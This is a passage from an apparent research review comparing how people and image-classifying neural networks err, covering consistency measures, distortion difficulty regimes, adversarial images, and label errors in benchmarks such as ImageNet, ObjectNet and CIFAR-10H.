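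The ranking was not random, however. Klein and colleagues compared each resampled ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (The paper mistakenly gives this share as 88%, which is the value of τ.) The benchmark therefore separates models near the top from those near the bottom, but usually not models with adjacent ranks. Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is also a rather strict test of whether they differ, because all the models saw the same images and some of the noise affects them equally.

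Results for individual distortions are less reliable than the overall average. For example, Klein and colleagues found wide intervals for phase-scrambled images, in which the fine patterns that make up a picture are shifted out of place. The models' rankings differ across the 17 sets, and only some of these rankings are strongly correlated, so a model's overall rank depends partly on which distortions the researchers included.

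Brain-Score uses the same human responses and has the same problem. It doesn't store the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them. Instead, they used their copying model to generate answers that would produce the published scores. They had to guess each model's accuracy and chose the middle of the mathematically possible range. A CLIP-trained vision transformer again came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

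These results weaken the case for small improvements more than the case for a general effect of training data. The two versions of ResNet-50 scored 0.208 and 0.211, a difference far too small to interpret. Pooling many models in the regression helps reduce noise, but the regression treats them as 52 separate pieces of evidence even though several share a design or a training set. This probably makes the effect of data look more certain than it is.

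### Sorting distortions by how hard people find them

Averaging over a whole benchmark also mixes easy images with nearly unrecognisable ones. The strength settings don't help separate them, because there is no obvious way to compare an amount of blur with a loss of contrast. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the distortions by how much they reduce people's accuracy. It uses 14 of the benchmark's 17 sets and tests 31 models.

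Their OOD score compares people's accuracy on distorted images with a baseline of 28 accuracy values from undistorted ones. They first convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values that would otherwise bunch up near 100%. Then

OOD score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

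On undistorted images the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If a distortion reduced everyone's accuracy to 75%, where the logit is 1.10, its score would be (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. At 50% accuracy the score would be about −7.6. A more negative score means a harder distortion. Every score uses the same standard deviation, so scores can be compared even when the distorted images look nothing alike. For example, one level of blur has about the same score as one level of an eidolon distortion.

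Xu and colleagues then fitted a set of overlapping bell curves to the scores and found that four described them best. They call the resulting groups regimes:

- In the reference regime, people do about as well as on undistorted images.
- In the near-OOD regime, their accuracy falls moderately.
- In the far-OOD regime, it falls much further, at different rates for different distortions. Few conditions lie in this range, so its boundaries are the least certain.
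- In the extreme-OOD regime, people are close to guessing.

People's consistency with one another changes along this scale. In the near-OOD regime, their κ was similar across distortions, which suggests that some images mislead most people. In the far-OOD regime, it fell sharply for some distortions, such as random noise, but stayed exceptionally high for very low contrast. In the extreme-OOD regime, it collapsed. Xu and colleagues excluded that regime from their comparison of models because people no longer shared a pattern of errors that a model could match.

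Which models were most consistent with people depended on the regime. In the near-OOD regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks generally had a higher κ with people than vision transformers, and the transformers had a higher κ than the convolutional networks only on blurred images. In the far-OOD regime, the convolutional networks were usually the least consistent with people, with a κ near zero for blur and random noise. The transformers did well on the three eidolon distortions, and the vision-language models did well on blur.

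Xu and colleagues also ranked the models by a combined score, which averages κ with a measure of shared wrong labels and divides the result by the human–human value. In the near-OOD regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks ranked significantly above transformers. In the far-OOD regime, vision-language models and transformers scored about the same, and both ranked above convolutional networks. (The paper's introduction swaps transformers and convolutional networks, but its abstract, results and discussion all give this order.) The small advantage for transformers in the 2021 regression could therefore depend on how many hard conditions the average included.

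Sorting images by human difficulty doesn't equalise the accuracy of people and models, so the limits on κ still apply. This may explain much of the convolutional networks' collapse in the far-OOD regime. The opposite mismatch may lower transformers' scores in the near-OOD regime, where they were often very accurate, sometimes more so than the other models. The scores probably do reverse, but the reversal could reflect where each family's accuracy breaks down as much as which image features its networks use.

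The comparison also can't isolate the effect of design, because the convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models learned from other data as well as text. Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet among the transformers, although it is a convolutional network. It is only one of nine models in that group, so this is unlikely to have changed the ranking much.

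### How secure is the human reference level?

Human–human κ depends on how consistently each person responds. Alvarez and Konkle, in *Decision-margin consistency*, measured this by repeating the line-drawing experiment with 45 people who saw every image twice. κ was only 0.54 between a person's first and second responses, and 0.31 between different people. Much of the disagreement between people therefore comes from variation in each person's own responses rather than from stable differences in how they see.

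This noise makes the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. When two people are compared, both sets of answers are noisy, but when a person is compared with a network, only the person's are, because standard networks always give the same answer to the same image. Noise therefore lowers human–human consistency more than it lowers human–machine consistency.

Alvarez and Konkle tried to remove the noise by comparing how hard each image is instead of comparing single responses. For people, they used the share of correct responses to an image. For a network, they used its margin, which is roughly its score for the correct category minus its highest score for any wrong one. They then correlated these measures across images. Agreement between groups of people was much higher by this measure than by κ, while agreement between people and networks was only modestly higher. Part of the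 increase comes from averaging over many people, so these correlations describe people as a group and aren't corrected κ values for individuals.

Differences in accuracy, by contrast, exaggerate the gap, because they lower a model's κ with people more than people's κ with one another. Klein and colleagues found that in many conditions of the 2021 benchmark, the mismatch in accuracy was so large that a model could reach only a very low κ. They advise against simply dropping these conditions, because the selection would differ for each model and the scores could not be compared. Nobody has yet worked out whether the benchmark overstates or understates the gap overall across all 17 sets.

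People were more consistent with one another than with nearly any model in the 2020 experiments, the 2021 benchmark and the analyses by Klein and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. These four results are not independent, because both later analyses use human responses from the 2021 benchmark, which reuses the earlier responses to cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. The 45 people tested by Alvarez and Konkle provide a separate check for the line drawings. Their κ with one another was 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 among the original ten people.

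## Do people and networks give the same wrong answer?

κ can't answer this question because it records only whether each response is right or wrong. Suppose a person and a network each label ten photographs, six of dogs and four of cats. Both recognise every dog and miss every cat, but the person calls the cats bears and the network calls them bottles. They succeed and fail on exactly the same photographs, so κ is 1, yet they never give the same wrong label.

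Whether an error looks alien depends on which wrong label is given. Someone who mistakes a blurred cat for a bear has probably made out fur and four legs. If a network labels the same picture "bottle", that suggests it has used something quite different in the picture, or nothing in it at all.

### Measures that use the labels

Unlike a confusion matrix, which pools errors by category, misclassification agreement compares the labels image by image. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced the measure, which applies Cohen's kappa to the labels chosen on the inputs that both decision-makers get wrong:

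misclassification agreement = (observed label agreement − expected label agreement) / (1 − expected label agreement)

Observed label agreement is the share of these inputs on which both give the same wrong label. Expected label agreement is the share on which they would match if each used every label as often as it actually did but chose independently of the other.

Suppose a person and a network both fail on the same 12 images. Each answers "dog" six times, "bear" three times and "cat" three times, and their labels match on seven images. Observed label agreement is 7/12, or 0.583. Expected label agreement is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Misclassification agreement is therefore (0.583 − 0.375) / 0.625, or about 0.33.

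A network that answers "bottle" to everything has a misclassification agreement of zero with any person whose wrong answers vary, because it matches the person exactly as often as chance predicts. But a high score doesn't prove that something in the individual image misled both. If a person and a network call every cat they miss a dog and every truck they miss a car, the score is 1, although their wrong labels depend only on the category.

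The measure also relies on little data. Two people who are each right on 75% of 160 images, with a κ of 0.4, are both wrong on only about 22 of them. One more matching label among those images would raise their observed label agreement by nearly five percentage points.

Class-level error divergence compares the kinds of mistakes two decision-makers make, even if they saw different images. For each correct category, the researcher calculates the proportion of errors that went to each wrong label. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far the two sets of proportions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if a person labels 80% of misclassified cats as dogs and 20% as bears, while a network does the reverse, the divergence for cats is about 0.28. The final value is an average across categories, giving more weight to those with more errors.

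Researchers usually add half an imaginary error to every possible label first, so that a handful of real errors can't produce extreme proportions. With 16 categories, this adds eight imaginary errors to each correct category, so two decision-makers that make very few real errors will look alike even if those errors differ.

### People, monkeys and networks on the same objects

Wrong answers are easier to interpret when each question has only one. *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) used a two-choice task to test people, macaque monkeys and convolutional networks. An image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by pictures of two objects, such as a zebra and a dog, and the observer picked the object that had been in the image. The 24 objects made 276 such pairs.

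The researchers collected 927,296 responses from 1,472 people online and 836,117 from five monkeys, which earned juice for correct answers. They placed computer-rendered objects at random sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the object. The networks ranged from AlexNet to Inception-v3. All were already trained on ImageNet, and the researchers retrained only the final layer of each to distinguish the 24 objects.

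Performance was scored as d′, a standard measure of how well an observer tells things apart:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

For zebras, the hit rate is how often observers recognise a zebra, and the false-alarm rate is how often they choose "zebra" when the image shows something else. Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Subtracting the converted false-alarm rate prevents an observer who favours "zebra" from seeming good at recognising zebras. Rajalingham and colleagues calculated d′ at four levels of detail, which they call behavioural signatures.

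| Signature | What each score describes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Object against all others | How well observers recognise an object | 24 |
| Object against one other | How well they tell two objects apart | 276 |
| Image against all other objects | How well they recognise the object in one image | 240 |
| Image against one other object | How well they reject one wrong object for one image | 5,520 |

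The last signature is the most relevant to shared wrong answers, because it measures which wrong objects each image tends to be confused with. For both image-level signatures, the researchers subtracted the average for images of the same object. Otherwise, a network could score well just by being less accurate on zebras than on elephants. Differences between images of the same object accounted for more than half of the variation in people's image-level scores (52% and 58% for the two signatures).

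The researchers then correlated the signatures of people with those of monkeys and networks, correcting for noise so that a perfect copy of the human pattern would score 1. People, monkeys and networks shared a pattern of confusions at the object level, but every network differed significantly from both people and monkeys at the image level.

The size, position, angle and contrast of the objects didn't explain the difference. The difference also remained when the researchers changed Inception-v3, the most humanlike of the networks. For example, they tried giving its input the uneven sharpness of human vision and training it on about 6.9 million rendered images. Two systems can evidently confuse the same objects without making errors on the same images, so matching confusion matrices are weak evidence of humanlike errors.

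These results describe people as a group. Each person completed only about 150 trials, and the researchers pooled the responses. Pooling gave them about 1,400 responses to each of the 240 images, or roughly 60 for each wrong object. These data are enough to estimate how tempting an answer is on average, but not to predict which person will choose it.

Monkeys are a useful comparison because they can perform the task without language. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* later reported that image-by-image correlations with people were 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, so much of the human pattern doesn't depend on words. But some human judgements seem to draw on more than vision. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on newer experiments by Zhang and colleagues, notes that monkeys behaved most like networks trained on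 images alone, while people were closer to networks trained to match images with language.

### False leads in distorted images

People often give the same wrong answer when an image is only moderately distorted. Xu and colleagues call this a "false lead", meaning that the distortion hides the correct object and makes a particular wrong one look plausible. Networks often give the same wrong answer too. In the near-OOD regime, where people's accuracy falls moderately, several of the 31 networks had nearly as much misclassification agreement with people as people had with one another. All three families of networks did about equally well on power-equalised images, which all have the same balance of coarse and fine detail.

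Misclassification agreement and κ often differed. In the near-OOD regime, people had similarly high κ values for random noise and for blur, but they agreed on the wrong label much more often for noise. On one of the eidolon distortions, κ was comparatively low, while misclassification agreement was exceptionally high both among people and between people and networks. Pairs of observers failed on rather different images, but when both got an image wrong, they tended to give it the same wrong label.

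Very low contrast produced the opposite pattern. People agreed closely on which images they could recognise, but very little on the wrong labels they gave. This is probably because a nearly invisible picture doesn't resemble any other object, so people who can't recognise it have to guess.

As images become harder, agreement on wrong labels falls faster than κ. In the far-OOD regime, convolutional networks had very low misclassification agreement with people on every distortion. Vision-language models had higher agreement, especially on phase-scrambled and stylised images, and vision transformers came close to them in several conditions, although their values were also low. Strong blur still led people to the same wrong labels fairly often, but this was much less true of networks. Once people were close to guessing, even they almost stopped making the same wrong choices as each other.

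Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from language may make vision-language models' confusions more humanlike, although the models' different training images could also be the reason.

They also used class-level error divergence to compare people's mistakes across distortions. Conditions of similar difficulty produced more similar mistakes than conditions with the same type of distortion. The standardised difference between within-group and between-group comparisons was 0.60 when they grouped conditions by difficulty and 0.16 when they grouped them by type. Some of this effect may be an artefact, since easy conditions contain few errors and imaginary errors make sparse data look alike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that chance may therefore contribute. The misclassification results are also uncertain, because most conditions had only four observers, which gives six pairs of people.

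### Can people guess the label a network gave?

Adversarial images, which are made or altered to mislead a network, seem to provide the clearest examples of errors that no person would make. Some are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as an object. Others are ordinary photographs altered so that the network's answer changes but people can still recognise the object.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out a neural network's answer. In their first experiment, about 200 people saw 48 patterns that AlexNet had labelled as objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each pattern appeared with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, and people had to guess which one the machine had given. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. They still tended to choose it, though less often, when the alternative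 was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel".

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who matched the network more often than chance, which was at least 81% in every experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data by calculating the share of images on which people matched the network. By this measure, the agreement looked much weaker.

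| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
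| Photographs with a small altered area | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The contrast is greatest when people choose from 48 labels. People counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on at least two of the 48 patterns, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people matched the network on half or more of the patterns.

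An average of 10% is still nearly five times the chance level. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few patterns look like the object they are labelled as, such as one labelled "chainlink fence". Many others share only a colour or a simple shape with that object, which helps people rule out some labels.

To test this explanation, they showed 200 people ten of the patterns with four labels each. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. When the alternatives also fitted the pattern, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

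The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to be tempting, so some drop was to be expected. But the network had been more than 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, including the tempting ones. People noticed features that narrowed the answer to a group of objects, while the network chose one object.

The choice of image mattered just as much. When Dujmović and colleagues used the pattern that people had judged least like each object, people agreed with the network less often than chance, although the network was equally confident. In another experiment, they made static-like images that misled AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people chose the networks' labels no more often than chance for any of them. When the alternative labels were tempting, people weren't persuaded even by patterns that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. People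 agreed with one another more than with the networks.

A person can guess the label a network gave an image without making the same mistake. Zhou and Firestone therefore asked one group "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the network's answer. This group matched the network as often as the people who were guessing, so people didn't need a special theory of how machines see. But they had to choose from a list that contained no correct answer, and they couldn't reply that the pattern showed nothing.

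Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of the objects. They compare the task to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without believing that it is one. They add that networks can't make this distinction because they have to pick a label from their list, which is a good reason not to read too much into a network's strange label. People who choose "bagel" for a yellow blob may know that it isn't a bagel, so their choice doesn't show that they share the network's error. If they can anticipate the mistake without making it, they are well placed to catch it.

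### Do small alterations bias people too?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people would make the same mistakes as neural networks. Each of 38 people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by several noise masks, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some photographs so that ten convolutional networks would give the other answer. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which kept the amount of distortion but changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

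People made more mistakes on the altered photographs. Each of the 38 people took part in up to three category pairs, giving 91 comparisons, and the person was less accurate with the alteration than with its flipped version in 61 of them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors increased by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points. Its first experiment matches this one in design and in the number of people in each category pair, so it appears to use the same data and shouldn't count as a replication.

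With only two options, every human error matches the network's, so the extra errors could simply mean that the alteration covered something important in the picture. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with photographs for which neither option was correct. For example, they might alter an airplane towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the intended category more than half of the time in all three pairs, so the alteration influenced which answer they gave. This bias was statistically reliable only when they answered quickly.

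Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. Elsayed and colleagues had changed pixels by up to 32 or 40 brightness levels on a scale of about 255, whereas the new experiments used 2 to 16. In three experiments with just under 400 people each, participants compared two nearly identical versions of a photograph. In one experiment, for example, they might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

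The effect was real but small. Across all strengths, people chose the version altered towards the named category about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alteration, they chose it on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images. Inattention can't explain much of this difference. If people matched the network when paying attention and guessed otherwise, they would have to guess on about 94% of trials to average 52%.

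Some of the same features seem to influence both people and networks. Images that had a stronger effect on the network tended to have a stronger effect on people, although the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29. In another experiment, 396 people compared alterations made with a convolutional network and with a vision transformer. They judged the transformer's alterations, which contained more edges, to be more like the intended category.

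When people had to classify a single altered photograph, they made few errors even at the largest of these strengths. The alteration biased people slightly, but it made the network give a wrong answer. To test whether people and networks choose the same wrong label, an experiment must offer people the correct answer and several wrong ones. None of the main adversarial experiments did this. The distorted-image experiments did, so they are better evidence that people and networks sometimes make the same mistake.

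## Are the same ordinary photographs hard for both?

People and good networks get most unaltered photographs right, so these photographs provide fewer errors to compare than distorted ones do. Researchers have to search for difficult photographs, and how they search partly determines how different people and networks appear.

### Photographs that a network has already got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for photographs that people can recognise but networks can't. They picked 200 ImageNet categories that nobody should mix up, such as Persian cats and candles, and downloaded pictures of them from sites where users label photographs, such as Flickr and iNaturalist. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers discarded a picture if either version got any crop right or gave the correct category more than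 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then hand-picked clear pictures that showed only one category.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the selection by hand left 80. The finished collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images.

This procedure exaggerates the difference between people and networks because the filter removes photographs that ResNet-50 gets right and the manual selection removes photographs that people find unclear. A photograph that is hard for both is therefore unlikely to be included, and one that is hard only for people cannot be. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, but the estimate is for graduate students who had memorised the categories to build the collection.

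A new ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary networks usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. ResNet-152 scored 6.1% on ImageNet-A, and the best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

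κ can't measure much on such a collection. With 90% accuracy for a person and 28.2% for DeiT-base, it can't exceed about 0.08. The two networks that did the filtering are wrong on every image, so their κ with people is zero by construction.

ImageNet-A is more useful for showing what misleads networks. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The networks' labels for different pictures of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". People are unlikely to make these mistakes. But a collection of failures can't show how common such failures are. The filter kept 11% of the dragonfly downloads, which is only a loose upper limit because some of those pictures were unclear or showed several categories.

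For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected difficult photographs without using a network to select them. They asked online workers to photograph household objects at home, and randomly varied the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint they requested, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, which in that respect makes the pictures easier than ImageNet's. ObjectNet contains 50,000 images from 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

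On the shared categories, networks released between 2012 and 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. These scores are also old, but the drop can't come from filtering out photographs the networks got right. The drop also seems specific to networks. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, showed people 2,500 photographs from each collection and found no difference in their accuracy between the two.

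ObjectNet isn't a representative sample of everyday scenes either, because it includes unusual arrangements such as chairs lying on beds. It tests whether a network can recognize objects without the usual backgrounds and viewpoints, as people evidently can.

### How many of the errors are real?

An ImageNet photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several things. In one photograph, a groom, a gown and a bow tie are prominent in the foreground, but the label is "picket fence". For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) collected the answers of 72 networks to 40,683 images, and three of the researchers judged all 182,597 distinct answers. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label.

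Photographs with more than one correct label distort a count of shared errors in both directions. If a person and a network both answer "groom" but the label is something else, they appear to share an error although both are right. If the label is "desk" and the person answers "desk" while the network answers "screen", the network appears to make an error that the person avoids, although both may be right.

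Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked every remaining mistake of a much stronger network. ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion adjustable weights, gave an answer outside the accepted labels for 676 of about 20,000 photographs, even though Shankar and colleagues had already added alternative labels to the set. A panel of five researchers decided that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, because the network's answer was right or debatable or the label was faulty. The other 378 were real errors.

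Some of the network's correct answers were hard to verify. In one photograph, it classified a yellow car as a "taxi", though only the colour suggested one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of the city's taxis and found the same model of car with the same licence plate design. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" but which the network classified as "bagel".

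The corrections raised the accuracy of the network, ViT-3B, from 96.3% to 97.9%, but raised that of the best human labeller, measured on 1,000 of the photographs, only from 97.3% to 97.4%. This is probably because Shankar and colleagues had already reviewed the human answers to those 1,000 photographs, whereas nobody had reviewed 221 of ViT-3B's answers. Without the second review, a comparison would have counted many of its correct or debatable answers as errors that only the network makes.

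Wrong labels, by contrast, create shared errors, and a small share of them can raise κ a lot. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each recognise 95% of the photographs and fail independently of each other. With 6% wrong labels, κ would be about 0.53. If they each recognised only 75%, the same wrong labels would produce a κ of about 0.15, because there would be many more real errors.

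A high κ on ordinary photographs may therefore come almost entirely from wrong labels. Wrong labels also raise human–human consistency, so using that as the reference level for a network doesn't correct for them.

Networks trained on ImageNet may have a further advantage over people, because they can learn the habits of its labellers, such as which of several objects they tended to name. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tested this by collecting new labels for the validation photographs. Recent networks had improved substantially less when scored on the new labels than on the old ones. The audits of mistakes don't fully correct for this, because they examine only answers that differ from the accepted labels, so a network that repeats a wrong label is still counted as correct.

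### Photographs that all networks get right or wrong

Even with better labels, most ImageNet photographs hardly distinguish one network from another. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP, a recurrent network, a self-supervised one and one that sees only small patches of the image. On 46.0% of the photographs, which they call "trivial", at least ten of the eleven networks were right. On another 11.5%, which they call "impossible", at least ten were wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could divide the networks more evenly than ten to one.

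This is very far from what independent errors would produce. In a related test, thirteen networks that differed in design or training details were right on 69% of the photographs on average. If all photographs had been equally hard and the networks had failed independently, all thirteen would have been right on about 0.8% of the photographs and all thirteen wrong on almost none. Instead, all thirteen were right on 48.2% and all thirteen were wrong on 14.3%.

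When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible photographs, κ between networks fell from around 0.7 to near zero in many cases. They conclude that these photographs had been hiding real differences between the networks. But part of the fall comes from the method, since they removed photographs because these same networks agreed on them. With only two networks, this would leave only photographs on which they disagreed, and κ would be negative even if the networks were nearly identical. With eleven or thirteen networks, the method still lowers κ, but by less. Meding and colleagues reply that any two networks could still have agreed on the remaining photographs, which is true, but the selection makes such agreement less likely.

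People can tell fairly well which photographs networks will fail on. Meding and colleagues showed observers without machine-learning experience pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and asked which would be easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. What makes a photograph hard is evidently partly the same for people and networks, although people can predict a network's error without making it themselves.

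To find out what people might be noticing, the researchers asked eight observers to describe 100 trivial, 100 impossible and 100 in-between photographs. The table shows how often the networks were right on photographs that the observers described in different ways, excluding photographs with known label errors.

| Observers' description | Networks' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear main category | 64% |
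| Possibly a main category | 44% |
| No main category | 37% |
| Normal presentation | 61% |
| Slightly odd presentation | 55% |
| Very odd presentation | 34% |

Networks did worse when the photograph was cluttered or showed the object in an unusual way. An unusual view can make an object hard for people to recognise, whereas clutter mainly makes it hard for them to guess which object the label refers to. For example, if a photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a groom in front of the fence, a person who answers "groom" is marked wrong, just as a network is.

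Some of the "impossible" photographs are therefore probably impossible for anyone who has to guess ImageNet's label. Meding and colleagues found that removing label errors made little difference to the overall pattern. But they found these errors with an algorithm that looks for wrong labels, and "picket fence" is correct, though most people would give a different label.

### How long people need to look

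Mayo and colleagues avoided both problems by cropping each photograph around its object and using only people to measure difficulty. Observers saw the photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. They then chose among 50 household objects with no time limit, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the observers recognise the object.

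The experiment collected 200,382 responses from 2,647 online workers to 4,771 photographs, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. Most photographs in both collections were easy for people, and the spread of difficulty was nearly the same in each. ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, which had made it much harder for networks, hardly made it harder for people, even at short viewing times.

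Within each collection, however, people and networks tended to find the same photographs hard. Most networks were much less accurate on photographs with a long minimum viewing time. A ResNet-50 also learned these photographs later in training, and smaller alterations were enough to make it misclassify them. Together, three such measures of difficulty for a network could predict whether a photograph needed a short, medium or long viewing time, but with only 47.7% accuracy. The measures therefore don't capture much of what makes people need more time.

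People eventually recognised the photographs that networks got wrong. Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with twelve people and 200 of the photographs. When they had ten seconds to look, they were almost perfect even on the hardest photographs. Online workers were about 10% less accurate in the same time, probably because some were distracted.

The definition of minimum viewing time explains part of this result. A photograph has a minimum viewing time of ten seconds only if at least half of the online workers recognised it in ten seconds, so the hardest group can't include photographs that most people fail to recognise. But the twelve laboratory observers were different people, and they did far better than the definition requires.

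Minimum viewing times for single photographs are also rough, because only seven people saw each photograph at each duration. If 40% of all people can recognise a photograph at 100 milliseconds, there is a 29% chance that at least four of seven will do so, which would make the photograph seem easier than it is. Averages over hundreds of photographs are much more reliable, but like other pooled measures, they don't show how individuals respond.

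CLIP came closest to the human pattern. In most other families, larger networks narrowed the performance gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy photographs but barely narrowed it on hard ones. Larger CLIP models improved on both easy and hard photographs, and Mayo and colleagues don't know why.

It is also unclear what makes a photograph slow to recognise. The hard ones often show partly hidden objects, poor lighting or untypical examples of a category. But the researchers found no correlation between viewing times and an existing set of human annotations for 16 properties, such as pose and lighting. They suggest that easy photographs are similar because they are typical, while hard ones are untypical in many different ways.

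### Photographs that people disagree about

Minimum viewing time and accuracy are both scored against a correct answer. For some photographs, the spread of people's answers is more informative. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These are tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. About 51 people judged each picture, with no time limit. Their dataset of answers is called CIFAR-10H.

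Suppose 30 of 51 people call a picture a cat and 21 call it a dog. Two people picked at random would give the same answer about half the time. If the official label is "cat", a network that answers "dog" is wrong, but it agrees with 41% of the people. If all 51 people had called the picture a cat, "dog" would be a mistake that no person made.

People agree almost unanimously on most pictures in CIFAR-10H. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored how far people's answers departed from the official label, and more than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1. It also reports that several networks trained on CIFAR-10 tended to misclassify pictures that were more ambiguous to people, and that this tendency grew stronger as the networks became more accurate. Improving networks apparently stop failing on the clear pictures first, so their remaining errors are increasingly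 on pictures that people disagree about.

Networks' probabilities still don't match the spread of people's answers. Peterson and colleagues compared the two across the ten categories, using their best conventionally trained network. On some pictures, the network's first choice matched that of most people, but its probability for that category was much higher or lower than the share of people who chose it, or its second choice differed from theirs. Accuracy and κ don't capture these differences because they count only the first choice.

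CIFAR-10H provides little evidence about photographs of normal size because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Peterson and colleagues chose such small images because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct categories that measuring disagreement would take many more responses. In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) object that the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H comes only from poor image quality. They collected 134 human judgements per image for cropped and corrupted pictures of mammals, and let people answer that they couldn't recognise the animal. But these pictures are closer to the distorted images of the laboratory experiments than to ordinary photographs.

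### Hard for people, for networks or for both?

People have more trouble than networks with distinctions that require specialist knowledge, especially between similar animals. ImageNet has 118 categories of dog alone. Shankar and colleagues tested five members of their own research team on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The five had practised on separate photographs, written a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a judge of dog shows. The best of them was still right on only 95.4% of the animals and other organisms, compared with 99.0% of the objects, using the corrected labels of Vasudevan and colleagues. About 19 of this person's roughly 25 errors were on organisms. Greedy Soups, a second network that Vasudevan and colleagues examined, made about seven errors on organisms and seven on objects. People without the team's training would presumably do much worse on animals.

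There are too few errors to tell how much the person and the network share their mistakes, since one more shared error would raise κ by about 0.05. But the person made 19 errors on organisms and the network made only seven, so the network must have avoided most of the person's errors there.

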